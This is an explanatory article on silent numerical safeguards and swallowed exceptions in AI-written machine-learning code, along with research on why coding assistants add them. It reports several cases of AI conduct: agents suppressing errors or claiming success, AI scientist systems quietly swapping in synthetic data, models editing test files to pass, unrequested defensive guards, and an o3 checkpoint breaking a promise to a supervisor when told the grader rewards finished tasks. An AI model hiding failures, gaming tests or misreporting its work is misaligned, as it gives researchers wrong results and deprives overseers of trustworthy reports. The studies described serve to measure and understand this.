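# Silent numerical safeguards in AI-written machine-learning code

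## What a silent safeguard is and how it can distort an experiment

A *silent safeguard* is code that keeps a program running, or keeps its numbers in range, without reporting that it acted. Typically, it is one line that caps values at 10, adds a hundred-millionth to a denominator, or returns zero when a calculation fails. Programmers wrote such lines long before AI systems could write code. *Coding assistants*, which are AI systems that write or edit code by completing lines or working as agents on a whole repository, often add safeguards that nobody requested. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, describes programs that pass their tests but, when something fails, keep running in a degraded state with no sign of it in the output.

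In research code, such a line runs between the model and the measurement. Interpretability experiments, which study a neural network's internal values, and safety experiments, which measure behavior such as refusal or deception, both produce numbers that people compare. A safeguard, which usually exists to protect an arithmetic operation, can change those numbers or hide the bug that produced them.

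### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers do most numerical work in a *floating-point* format, which is a finite set of numbers. In *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020), the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham writes each member of the set as ±m × 2^(e−t) in the binary case, where m is a whole number of at most t bits and e is an exponent with a lower and an upper limit. A result that falls between two members goes to the nearer one. This *rounding* puts x(1 + δ) in place of x, and within the normal range of the format δ is never larger than the *unit roundoff*, 2^(−t). Higham's *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 Versus bfloat16* (2018) gives the figures for the three formats that matter most in machine learning:

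| Format | Unit roundoff | Smallest positive number at full precision | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 (32-bit) | 6.0e-8 | 1.2e-38 | 3.4e38 |
| fp16 (16-bit) | 4.9e-4 | 6.1e-5 | 6.55e4 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 3.9e-3 | 1.2e-38 | 3.4e38 |

The 16-bit formats round coarsely. In fp16, 2048 + 1 returns 2048, so a counter that adds one at a time stops at 2048.

A result too large for the number format *overflows* to infinity, which programs print as `inf`, and a non-zero result too small for the format *underflows* to zero. In fp16, the square of 300 is infinite and the square of 0.0001 is zero. An intermediate step can also overflow even when the final answer would fit. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a page in the neural-network library's documentation, shows that the length of the vector (1e20, 1e20) comes out infinite in fp32 because the squares overflow, although the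 true length, 1.4142e20, is within range.

Operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity, return *NaN*, short for "not a number". Higham's *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* (2020) explains that infinity and NaN make the number system closed, so every operation returns a member of the system, and that arithmetic on a NaN returns another NaN. An invalid operation therefore need not stop the program. The NaN spreads into whatever depends on it, and a researcher who finds it in the final table knows that something went wrong. But a comparison such as NaN > 0.5 returns False, so a threshold can turn a NaN into an ordinary negative result. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) points out that graphics processors lack the exception flags of ordinary processors, so developers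 have to write their own checks.

Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le (2022) trace one such failure in *DeepStability*, using softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. With scores of 10, 100 and 1000, exponentiation overflows to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. When they trained a digit classifier with this version of softmax, one class probability underflowed to zero and the next step divided by it. After a couple of passes through the data, the weights and the loss were all NaN, but training continued. Subtracting the largest score from every score before exponentiating prevents this. The largest exponential is then exactly 1, so nothing overflows and the denominator cannot be zero, and the result is mathematically the same.

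### The five kinds

That cure changes the route to the answer and leaves the answer alone. The measures below act on the values themselves. Each takes one line of Python:

```python
x = torch.clamp(x, min=-10, max=10)              # clamp
loss = -torch.log(p + 1e-8)                      # epsilon term
v = v / v.norm()                                 # normalization
scores = torch.nan_to_num(scores)                # replacement of invalid values
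with suppress(Exception): score = grade(answer)  # swallowed exception, with a fallback
```

A *clamp*, or clip, replaces any value outside a set range with the nearest limit of that range. PyTorch's *torch.clamp* computes min(max(x, lower limit), upper limit). With an upper limit of 10, for example, 7 stays 7, while 12 and 4,000 both become 10.

An *epsilon term* is a small constant added to a logarithm's argument or to a denominator. At p = 0, the epsilon term in the second line changes the loss from infinity to 18.4, a value determined entirely by the choice of 1e-8.

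*Normalization* rescales values to a fixed size or spread. The third line divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8) and any information in the length is lost. Another common form subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Batch normalization, a standard network layer, does this with epsilon added to the variance. It computes (x − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε), then applies a learned scale and offset.

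The fourth line replaces values that are already NaN or infinite. By default, PyTorch's *torch.nan_to_num* turns NaN into zero and positive infinity into the largest finite value of the format, about 3.4e38 in fp32. In an average, a substituted zero looks like any real zero, whereas a single 3.4e38 outweighs all the other values and so is easier to notice.

A *swallowed exception* is an error that the code catches and does not pass on. In the last line, `suppress` discards any error that `grade` raises, so `score` keeps its earlier value, called the *fallback*. The fallback is 0.0 if the programmer set `score` to 0.0 beforehand, or the previous answer's score if the line sits in a loop that doesn't reset `score`. Programmers more often write this with `try` and `except` blocks, and the fallback can also be a substitute dataset or a simpler method.

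### What happens to the gradient

Training and many interpretability methods also depend on *gradients*, the rates at which a final quantity changes with each earlier value. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that PyTorch records the operations in the forward pass, then works backward through the record and multiplies their derivatives together using the chain rule. A numerical safeguard in the forward pass is one of those operations, so its derivative is included in the product.

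The derivative of a clamp is 1 inside its range and 0 outside it, as an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.round() gradient* explains. If a neuron has a value of 12 and the clamp's limit is 10, the neuron receives no gradient through the clamp, so a method that ranks neurons by their gradients may rate one of the strongest neurons as irrelevant. An epsilon term caps the logarithm's derivative at 1/ε. Dividing a vector by its length removes the gradient along the vector's own direction, because stretching the vector no longer changes the output.

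A safeguard can also repair a value and leave its gradient broken. In an example from PyTorch's *Distinguishing between 0 and NaN gradient*, dividing the vector (1, 1) by (0, 1) gives (infinity, 1), and a mask then keeps only the second entry. The loss is correctly 1, but the gradient is (NaN, 1) instead of (0, 1). In the backward pass, the discarded entry gets a gradient of zero, which the division multiplies by 1/0, and zero times infinity is NaN. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a set of such traps written up for the proof language Lean, avoids this by using a safe division in the recorded computation and applying the mask afterwards.

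### Two harms

A safeguard can alter a valid result even when the rest of the code is correct. Suppose a researcher adds a direction to a model's internal values to see how its behavior changes, and an AI assistant has written code that clamps those values to the range from −10 to 10. Values of 12 and 15 both become 10, so the experiment measures a weaker intervention than the one its write-up describes.

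The other harm is that a safeguard can hide the evidence of a bug upstream. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which end in an exception, a hang or a memory error, from silent bugs, which produce wrong outputs or wrong gradients and raise no error. Silent bugs are fairly common in the frameworks themselves. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reports 77 reproducible ones in TensorFlow, found by inspecting 1,168 issues. Safeguards add more by turning crash bugs into silent ones. Of the 397 numerical bugs that Rathnasuriya and colleagues collected from GPU programs, 181 produced an error message and 179 produced wrong results. If the code containing the first group were wrapped in a handler that catches every error and returns a default, many of those bugs would produce wrong results instead.

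A clamp that is harmless in one program can hide a serious bug in another. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. Kloberdanz and colleagues record an implementation that returned 1.0000002 for two nearly parallel vectors. Clamping that result to the legal range changes it by two parts in ten million, which is harmless. But if the programmer forgets to divide by the vectors' lengths and the function returns 37, the clamp turns 37 into 1, a perfect match, and the results show no sign of the missing division. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, object on similar grounds to clamping a negative KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) at zero, since the rounding error behind it remains.

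### Unequal activation as a confound

Most experiments compare conditions, and one might hope that a safeguard present in both would cancel out. Whether it does depends on its *activation rate*, the share of cases in which it changed what the program did or returned. (The term has nothing to do with the activation of a neuron.)

Call the conditions A and B. In A the safeguard acts in a share a_A of cases and shifts those cases by d_A on average. The remaining cases do not move, so the mean of A moves by a_A·d_A. The mean of B moves by a_B·d_B in the same way. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

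```
measured difference = true difference + a_B·d_B − a_A·d_A
```

Suppose a score ranges from 0 to 1 and conditions A and B do not truly differ. The safeguard acts in 2% of cases in A and 12% of cases in B, and shifts the score by 0.5 each time. The measured difference is then 0.12 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05, all of it caused by the safeguard. If the true difference were −0.05, the same safeguard would cancel it.

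This is a *confound*, a difference between conditions, other than the one under study, that affects the measured outcome. A larger sample does not remove it. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 1,000 cases per condition the spurious difference of 0.05 is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, enough to pass the usual 5% significance test. With 10,000 cases per condition, it is about 7 standard errors from zero. In epidemiology, the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines systematic error as error that would persist even in an infinitely large study, and distinguishes misclassification that is equally likely in all groups from misclassification that is not. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* calls the unequal kind differential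 error and, in its simplest model, represents it as a shift in one group's mean relative to the other's, as in the formula above.

Unequal activation is likely in machine-learning experiments because the treatment itself often pushes values toward the safeguard. Adding a direction to a model's internal values makes some of them larger, so more of them reach the clamp. A prompt that draws out longer answers produces more timeouts and more text that the grading code cannot parse, and each failure becomes a fallback score. A single activation rate for the whole experiment (7% in the example, if the groups are the same size) does not show the imbalance. Even equal rates do not guarantee that the terms cancel, because the products a·d must match, and a clamp shifts a value of 4,000 much further than a value of 12.

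### Services, experiments and legitimate safeguards

None of these techniques is bad programming in itself. McConnell's *Code Complete*, a standard handbook of software construction, lists several of them among the reasonable responses to bad data: return a neutral value, substitute the closest legal value, reuse the previous answer, log a warning and continue, or shut down. For example, a thermometer calibrated from 0 to 100 degrees may reasonably report a reading below zero as zero. The choice depends on what the software is for. McConnell uses *robustness* to mean always trying to keep the software running, even if some results are inaccurate, and *correctness* to mean never returning an inaccurate result. A video game that draws a few pixels in the wrong color should keep running, since the next frame will correct them. Software that displays X-rays or controls a radiation dose should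 show an error or stop when it receives a bad value.

A web service is closer to the video game. Each request stands alone, most users prefer a partial answer to an error page, and an outage costs money by the minute. An experiment has no users waiting. Its only product is the number at the end, and one wrong case goes into the same average as all the good ones. After a crash, the researcher has to rerun the experiment, but a wrong number can end up in a paper and in the work that builds on it. Some robustness is still defensible in research code, because nobody wants to lose a three-day run to one malformed record. McConnell's option of logging the problem and continuing covers that case, provided the analysis counts the record as missing rather than scoring it as zero.

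Some safeguards belong in an experiment, and the developers of PyTorch and TensorFlow use them too. Kloberdanz and colleagues examined 252 code changes on numerical stability in the two libraries. Of these, 21 limited the range of an input and 63 rewrote a formula, in some cases by adding an epsilon term. A safeguard is legitimate if it is needed, deliberate, documented and visible when it takes effect.

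A safeguard is needed if valid inputs can reach a numerically unsafe range and no equivalent formula avoids the problem. An epsilon term in a hand-written softmax is not needed, because subtracting the largest score from every score avoids the problem without changing the result. A safeguard is deliberate if a person chose both the safeguard and its constant, and can explain, for example, why the limit is 10 rather than 100. It is documented if readers can find it in the methods, as they can find the ε in the formula for batch normalization.

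The ε in batch normalization enters every calculation, so the published formula is enough to disclose it. A clamp or a fallback acts only occasionally, so the user needs a count for each condition, because a_A and a_B cannot be worked out from the code. For work that is sensitive to infinities and NaNs, PyTorch's advice is to consider clamping or normalizing extreme inputs and to use `torch.isfinite()` to detect non-finite values. The detection has to come first, because once `nan_to_num` has run with its default settings, `isfinite` returns True for every entry.

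## How often coding assistants add safeguards

Researchers have counted one kind of silent safeguard, the swallowed exception, in public code. In the best comparison so far, AI-written files failed an exception-handling check about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones. Nobody appears to have counted clamps, epsilon terms or normalization steps in AI-written machine-learning code, so any estimate of how often they occur has to be inferred from general software.

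### Exception handlers in public repositories

The largest count covers 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that project histories attribute to one of five coding assistants. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran *static analysis*, which searches code for patterns without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They counted only new problems on changed lines. The most frequent was broad exception handling, which catches every type of error instead of only the expected ones, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all problems in Python. In one case, Claude Code rewrote how ArchiveBox loads its metadata and wrapped the loading step in a handler containing only `pass`, so a corrupt file would produce no data and no error message. The project fixed this within hours.

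The pattern is clearly common, but Liu and colleagues had no human commits to compare, so their count can't show that assistants produce it more often than people do. The issues also came in batches. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue at all, and those that did introduced 17.5 on average. AI commits even removed slightly more code smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748. (Code smells are maintainability problems, the category that includes broad handlers.)

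*AIRA* has a human baseline. William Parris, its sole author, suspected that training on human ratings pushes models toward code that avoids visible failure, and in April 2026 published a scanner with 15 checks for the patterns one would then expect. Six of them bear directly on silent safeguards:

- success reported after a critical step has failed
- swallowed exceptions
- fallbacks scattered through the code
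- return values such as `None` that could mean either "nothing there" or "something broke"
- startup code that carries on after a failed initialization
- degraded output presented as normal

Seven more checks cover lost audit records, switches that disable protections, unsupervised background tasks, protections relaxed outside production, decisions that depend on non-deterministic settings, failure paths with few tests, and retried writes that could take effect twice. The remaining two checks, for diverging copies of the same logic and outputs with no traceable origin, need a human reader. None of the checks covers numerical operations.

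In a pilot, Parris compared 300 files from accepted pull requests (proposed changes) written by coding agents with 300 human-written files from repositories whose latest commit predates January 2022. Each set had 100 files each in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The AI files averaged 0.267 high-severity findings and the human files 0.203. The difference came from JavaScript, where the AI files averaged 0.54 and the human files 0.17. The Python averages were nearly equal, at 0.11 for the AI files and 0.12 for the human files. In TypeScript the human files had more findings, but a single file contributed 22 of their 32.

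Parris then rebuilt the human side from a new pool of pull-request files, matched the two sides on language and file size, and took at most four files from any repository. That left 955 files on each side. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings against 0.242 for the human files, a ratio of 1.8. All three languages pointed the same way: 0.682 against 0.367 in JavaScript, 0.319 against 0.224 in TypeScript, and 0.293 against 0.129 in Python. The failures that *AIRA* lists by type of check are less uniform:

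| Check | Pilot, AI / human (300 files each) | Matched, AI / human (955 files each) |
|---|---|---|
| Exception handling | 61 / 43 | 263 / 185 |
| Protections relaxed outside production | 6 / 8 | 23 / 13 |
| Background tasks | 15 / 28 | 80 / 96 |
| Degraded output presented as normal | 11 / 7 | 43 / 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 14 / 12 | 33 / 35 |
| Ambiguous return values | 7 / 9 | 30 / 32 |

The matched comparison shows no gap in fallbacks, ambiguous return values or degraded output, although all three are similar to swallowed exceptions. The data therefore support the claim that AI-written files contain more suspect exception handling, but not the broader claim that AI-written code hides failures in every way.

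Most machine-learning research code is in Python, and the Python result is less stable than it looks. Between the pilot and the matched comparison, the human rate hardly moved (0.12 to 0.129), while the AI rate rose from 0.11 to 0.293. The change came from the sample of AI files, so better human controls can't explain it. Findings also cluster heavily in a few files, as the TypeScript outlier showed. The true AI-to-human ratio for Python could therefore be well below the matched figure of 2.3.

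*AIRA* has other limitations. It assigns severity by fixed rules, and it reports neither a check of the findings against human judgment nor a confidence interval for the matched comparison. The comparison is also observational, and files matched on language and size can serve different purposes. Code that calls a payment service, for example, needs more error handling than code that sorts a list. Some of the human files may contain undeclared AI code, which would make the measured gap too small. The same person proposed the hypothesis, wrote the checks and ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be very useful.

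### Protection against failures that cannot happen

Counting handlers doesn't show which ones are needed. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, which determines whether a particular safeguard is needed. The researchers reviewed 18,922 logged sessions between developers and coding agents and identified 5,574 stretches in which an agent guarded against a risk that the available evidence had already settled. They sorted these into 44 recurring situations, from which they built 200 task pairs in 50 open-source repositories, 34 in Python and 16 in Go.

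In one pair of tasks, the agent is asked to replace two expressions in a file with `int.bit_count()`, a method added in Python 3.10. In one version, the repository requires Python 3.10 or later, so the method is always available and the benchmark counts a fallback for older versions as unnecessary. In the other, a fallback makes sense because a note in the file mentions a separate tool that uses a copy of the file and still runs on Python 3.8.

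The team ran eight models, four from Anthropic in Claude Code and four from OpenAI in Codex, three times on each of the 400 task versions, or 9,600 runs in all. An AI judge looked for safeguards that went beyond what the fact allowed. It agreed with human labels on 96.5% of 200 held-out runs, and a second judge from a rival company gave rates within three percentage points of the first for every model. When the fact ruled a safeguard out, agents still added it in 11.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 58.7% (Claude Opus 5) of runs. The average was 24.2%, half the 48.4% rate when the fact was absent.

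This work includes backups, repeated test runs and requests for confirmation, which are not silent safeguards. Luo and colleagues don't report guards and fallbacks separately, although their judge recorded them. The nearest figure is the rate of unnecessary protection in the 50 pairs where evidence, usually in the repository, shows that a failure cannot occur. It averaged 30.2% and ranged from 12.7% to 48.7%, depending on the model. Judging by the situations' descriptions, 28 of these pairs concern guards, broad exception handling, silent defaults or fallbacks in the code, and the other 22 concern things like backups and locks.

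Removing the fact raised that average only to 39.2%, so it made little difference whether the failure was possible. But the rate fell from 78.5% to 26.4% when the instruction limited how much checking to do. Agents may add guards by habit, or they may never have read the file that showed the guard was pointless. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right.

Passing the task's tests also does not indicate that a run avoided unnecessary protection. Runs with unnecessary protection passed 92.7% of the time, compared with 94% for all runs in which the fact was present. Across the eight models, the more successful ones tended to add more unnecessary protection (rank correlation 0.55, p = 0.17). This correlation is not statistically significant, but eight models are too few to rule out a real link.

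These percentages don't measure how often agents add safeguards in everyday work. The tasks come from situations in which agents had already overreacted, which raises the rates, but the judge ignored extra protection unrelated to the one controlled fact, which lowers them. Human programmers didn't attempt the tasks, so there is no baseline for what a careful person would add. When 20 experienced developers rated successful runs from the group where the failure was impossible, they would have accepted the output unchanged in 45% of cases with unnecessary protection and 78% of cases without it.

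Scattered reports describe the same behavior. The app-building benchmark *AppForge* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-5 added null checks and several levels of fallback that the requirements didn't call for. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 issue reports about AI coding tools and models and confirmed 547 safety failures. They write that agents unable to complete a task often suppress errors or claim success instead of stopping. Users can only report what they notice, so issue reports can't show how often this happens and probably miss the cases that are hardest to notice.

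### Missing checks alongside extra handlers

Other researchers have found that AI-written code can have too little protection. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models from 2024 on 230 Java tasks and compared each answer that compiled to the human-written original. On average, 43.1% of these answers were less robust than the original, 42.9% were equally robust and 14.1% were more robust.

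"Robust" has a narrow meaning here. Li and colleagues collected the elementary conditions in each piece of code, such as `x > 5`, and called the model's set A and the human's set B. Their index is

```
RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α·|A \ B|) / |B| − 1,   with α = 1
```

The first term in the brackets counts the conditions that both versions share, and the second counts the model's extra ones. With α = 1 they add up to all of the model's conditions, so the formula reduces to |A|/|B| − 1. The index is therefore negative whenever the model wrote fewer conditions than the human, regardless of what those conditions do. Li and colleagues also examined the weaker answers more closely and traced over 90% of the deficiencies to a missing conditional check. Of those omissions, 70% were in the first line of the function, where a programmer would normally test for an empty or invalid input. Exception handling differed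 little, with try-catch blocks in 1% to 3% of the generated code and 2% to 3% of the human code.

Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three lightweight commercial models write 450 Python scripts for construction-safety calculations. Only 16% contained any error handling, from 3.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of the 384 scripts that ran, 45.3% applied the safety rules wrongly with no sign of a problem. Most scripts also invented missing inputs, such as the type of soil around a trench, but these were not unrequested fallbacks, because Uddin's prompt told the models to hardcode realistic values for anything missing. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) also found missing error handling in the files that control how software is built, where it accounted for 63 of the 364 new problems in AI-written changes.

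Missing checks and extra handlers can coexist because they do different jobs. A check tests an input before the code uses it, while a handler catches whatever goes wrong afterwards. The following function lacks the check and has the handler:

```python
def mean_score(answers):
    try:
        return sum(grade(a) for a in answers) / len(answers)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

This code doesn't check for an empty list, so an empty list causes a division by zero, which the handler turns into a score of 0.0. A misspelled variable inside `grade` also gives 0.0. A careful programmer might have begun with `if not answers: raise ValueError("no answers")` and left out the handler. Because this version lacks the check and includes the handler, it would count as less robust in the study by Li and colleagues and would be a natural target for the exception check in *AIRA*. The two faults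 also compound, since every missing check sends more errors to the handler.

None of these studies measured both missing and unnecessary safeguards in the same files, so it is unknown whether the two usually occur together. The age of the models could instead explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Li and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, and 45.8% of the code from the smaller Qwen model was less robust than the human version, compared with 33.9% for the larger one. The far more capable models in ParanoiaEval added unnecessary safeguards. The evidence on recent assistants is therefore mainly of excess safeguards, although ParanoiaEval would not have detected missing ones.

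### What reviewers and tests catch

*AIRA* includes a small test of whether a second AI system can find what the first one added. A language model, MiniMax M2, reviewed code from a private system built with AI help. On three files that it received whole, the model passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed, including all of the failed checks in two of the files. Those 17 included the checks for swallowed exceptions and fallbacks. When given the entire repository, the model reported no problems where the scanner had 3,297 findings, but the prompt was too long and part of the code was lost, so the comparison means little. The three-file result is only suggestive because it covers one model and one codebase, and no person settled the disputed cases, some of which may have been false alarms by the scanner.

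Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied a related failure in automated code repair. They ran seven agent frameworks, all based on GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks and collected 1,030 usable runs. In 170 of these, the patch passed the available functional checks but left or created a security weakness. The agent had omitted a required protection in 82 cases, introduced a new weakness in 52, and added a protection that was incomplete or easy to bypass in 36. In one task, the code built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call, so the cause of the problem remained, as it does when a clamp is placed over a bug.

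Several of the frameworks assign one agent to review the others' work. In the three most common patterns among the multi-agent systems, which account for 87 of the 170 failures, the reviewing agent let the problem through. This doesn't give a miss rate, because Bai and colleagues started from flaws in finished patches, which excludes any flaw that a reviewer had caught and corrected.

Tests seldom run safeguards such as error handlers. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and finds that error handling is the least-tested part of the changes. Up to 81% of the error-handling code in Python and up to 86% in Java is never run by a test. A handler can therefore run for the first time during the real experiment.

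A much larger study, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), seems to point the other way. In it, human bug fixes follow AI commits less often than chance would predict, across three coding agents and over 60 million bug-fix commits. This is good evidence against the idea that AI-written code is generally buggier, but weaker evidence about silent safeguards. People fix only the bugs they notice, so a safeguard that hides a bug also prevents the fix that such a study would count.

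### Clamps, epsilon terms and normalization

These figures all come from general software, and none of them covers numerical safeguards. The studies' tools couldn't have counted them, because standard code checkers have a rule against a bare `except`, but `torch.clamp` is an ordinary function call and `+ 1e-8` is ordinary arithmetic. The lack of a count therefore doesn't mean these safeguards are rarely added.

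Adding 1e-8 to a denominator keeps a program running, just as wrapping a file read in an error handler does, so whatever leads a coding assistant to add handlers could also lead it to add numerical safeguards. ParanoiaEval comes closest to testing for these safeguards, with 11 pairs about values that the program's own logic already keeps valid. The typical unnecessary additions in those pairs include range guards, which test a value against limits much as a clamp does.

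It is less clear that assistants add numerical safeguards more often than people do. Human programmers use them too, including in the PyTorch and TensorFlow source code, so an assistant that only imitated such code would write many epsilon terms, but no more than people do. For someone reviewing an experiment, this comparison matters less than the number of safeguards in that experiment's code, which can't be determined from a published rate.

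*Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026) is the closest study on the numerical side. It tests whether models can find inputs that expose rounding errors and rewrite unstable formulas to be more accurate. The models rewrote formulas on request, so the results measure their skill at the task, not how often they make such changes unasked.

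For research code, the closest evidence concerns substitute data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines AI scientist systems, which run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. One system, Agent Laboratory, created a synthetic dataset in one run. Another, The AI Scientist v2, sometimes used smaller or synthetic datasets that needed less computation instead of the full ones it was given. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the substitution, so a reader would have assumed the scores came from the full data.

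## Why assistants write code that avoids visible failure

Coding assistants may add silent safeguards for three main reasons. Training may have rewarded code that runs to the end, models may have copied human programmers' habits, or laboratories may have trained newer models on the choices of users who accept any code that runs. All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different things about when the habit appears and which safeguards it produces.

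### Training reward

After learning to predict text, most current models go through *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In coding tasks the grader is often a set of automated tests.

Suppose a model writes a function that looks up a price in a database but gets the table's name wrong, and the test checks only that the function returns a number. The query raises an error, so the test fails. If the model adds an exception handler that returns 0 on any error, the test passes. The table's name is still wrong, and a failed query now returns the same value to the rest of the program as a real price of 0.

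A little arithmetic shows when training would favor the handler. Suppose the code wrongly raises an error in a share p of the test cases, and the fallback satisfies the test in a share q of those. Suppose also that a share s of the cases require an error, for example on invalid input, and that the handler swallows it. If each passed case scores 1, adding the handler changes the average score by

```
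change in score = p·q − s
```

With p = 5%, q = 20% and s = 0, the handler gains only one percentage point. But when no test requires an error, the handler can never cause a loss, so the tests never reward leaving it out. If 2% of the cases require an error, the handler loses one percentage point instead. The argument therefore depends on how often training tests require errors, and outsiders generally can't see those tests.

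If a test trains a small network for a few steps and checks that the loss is finite, a numerical safeguard such as an epsilon term or `nan_to_num` can make a failing run pass.

In *AIRA*, William Parris calls this idea the *Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis* and presents it as a proposal. In Parris's version, human raters penalize a crash more than a wrong or degraded result, so training pushes models toward code that looks correct under the conditions people are most likely to check. The hypothesis grew partly out of Parris's work on governance software, where coding agents kept putting silent exception handlers into code meant to preserve audit records. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) made a similar diagnosis that October, writing that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blaming reinforcement learning.

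*AIRA* found a higher rate of suspect exception handling in AI-written files, which fits the hypothesis but also fits other explanations. If assistants are rewarded for avoiding visible failure, they should write fewer checks that raise an error on bad input, since these make failures visible, and more handlers that suppress errors. General caution would lead them to write more of both. The studies of missing checks and of unnecessary handlers covered different models, so they can't test this prediction.

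### The Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, describes the closest experiment. It tests whether a model's coding style depends on what the model believes its grader rewards, a kind of dependence the paper calls *reward-seeking*. The researchers looked at three style choices: defensive coding or failing with an error, list comprehensions or loops, and double or single quotation marks. Defensive coding means wrapping operations in `try` and `except` with a fallback instead of stopping at an `assert` or an unguarded `raise`. The researchers treated all three choices as neutral matters of style, although in research code the choice between a fallback and an error can change the result.

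To change a model's beliefs, the researchers generated about 4,600 synthetic documents for each belief, including news articles, internal memos and style guides, and continued the model's training on them. One invented style guide claims that defensive code had 72% fewer test failures from crashes. The documents described only what people or graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply copy an example.

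In early trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to assume that other parties shared it. The researchers therefore taught opposing preferences together. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants handlers and users want assertions, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers written in the defensive style, the measure is

```
gap = logit R(grader wants handlers, users want assertions)
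    − logit R(grader wants assertions, users want handlers)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))
```

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. For example, rates of 80% and 50% give a gap of 1.39. The team first tried the method on models it had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three styles.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model, without the safety training that usually follows. The researchers set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against one another in pairs, which required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over the three styles and 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against each of the other three, with a posterior probability of 1.000 in every case.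 Pairs without the grader changed much less. The evidence for growth was weak on a set of 133 ordinary programming exercises, perhaps the evaluation closest to everyday use, with probabilities between 0.60 and 0.81 depending on the pair.

These results are only weak evidence about where defensive coding comes from. The o3 gaps are averages over the three styles, so defensive coding could have contributed much or little to the increase. In other models the three styles tended to rise and fall together, but each of those correlations is based on only three points. The gap is also a difference between two rates, so it doesn't show how often a model ordinarily codes defensively. A model that wraps nearly everything in handlers can have the same gap as one that rarely uses them.

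The ordinary rate is more relevant to the habit's origin. Højmark and colleagues measured it on short Python tasks before any training on synthetic documents, and describe the `try`/`except` rate as similarly close to one end of the scale at every checkpoint. This suggests the RL between the first and last checkpoints did not change the habit much. But the first checkpoint had already undergone some RL, so the habit could have formed earlier. A rate near 0% or 100% also has little room to move, and short, self-contained functions offer few chances to hide a failure.

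Two more models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, came from Redwood Research, another safety organization. It had trained these open-weight models with RL on coding tasks graded by unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, both followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely than the unmodified versions did, for defensive coding as well as the other styles. For list comprehensions, the average difference in rates rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. But in a longer task, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote `try` and `except`, with or without the extra RL. Rewarding a model for passing tests evidently doesn't always produce exception handlers, perhaps because a model that can edit the tests doesn't need them.

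That longer task also comes closest to testing whether an agent will hide a failure or admit it. The agent must promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then either break the promise or leave the task unfinished. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and in 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. By the late checkpoint, then, whether the agent accepted a visible failure depended heavily on what the documents said would score well.

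The experiment therefore supports one part of the reward explanation, that RL can make a model's behavior, including its coding style, more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that real graders reward handlers, because the researchers invented the preferences. Parris's hypothesis also doesn't require a model to have beliefs about its grader, because training can reinforce a habit in a model that has no concept of being graded, just as it can teach correct indentation.

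### Imitation of human code and advice

Models learn to program largely from what people have written, and people recommend some of these safeguards. Zhang, Cruz and van Deursen (2022), in *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications*, compiled 22 common faults from research papers, blog posts, Stack Overflow questions and code changes. One of the faults is leaving a safeguard out. Under the heading "Missing the Mask of Invalid Value", they advise developers to clip a logarithm's argument:

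```python
tf.log(x)                                   # before
tf.log(tf.clip_by_value(x, 1e-10, 1.0))     # after
```

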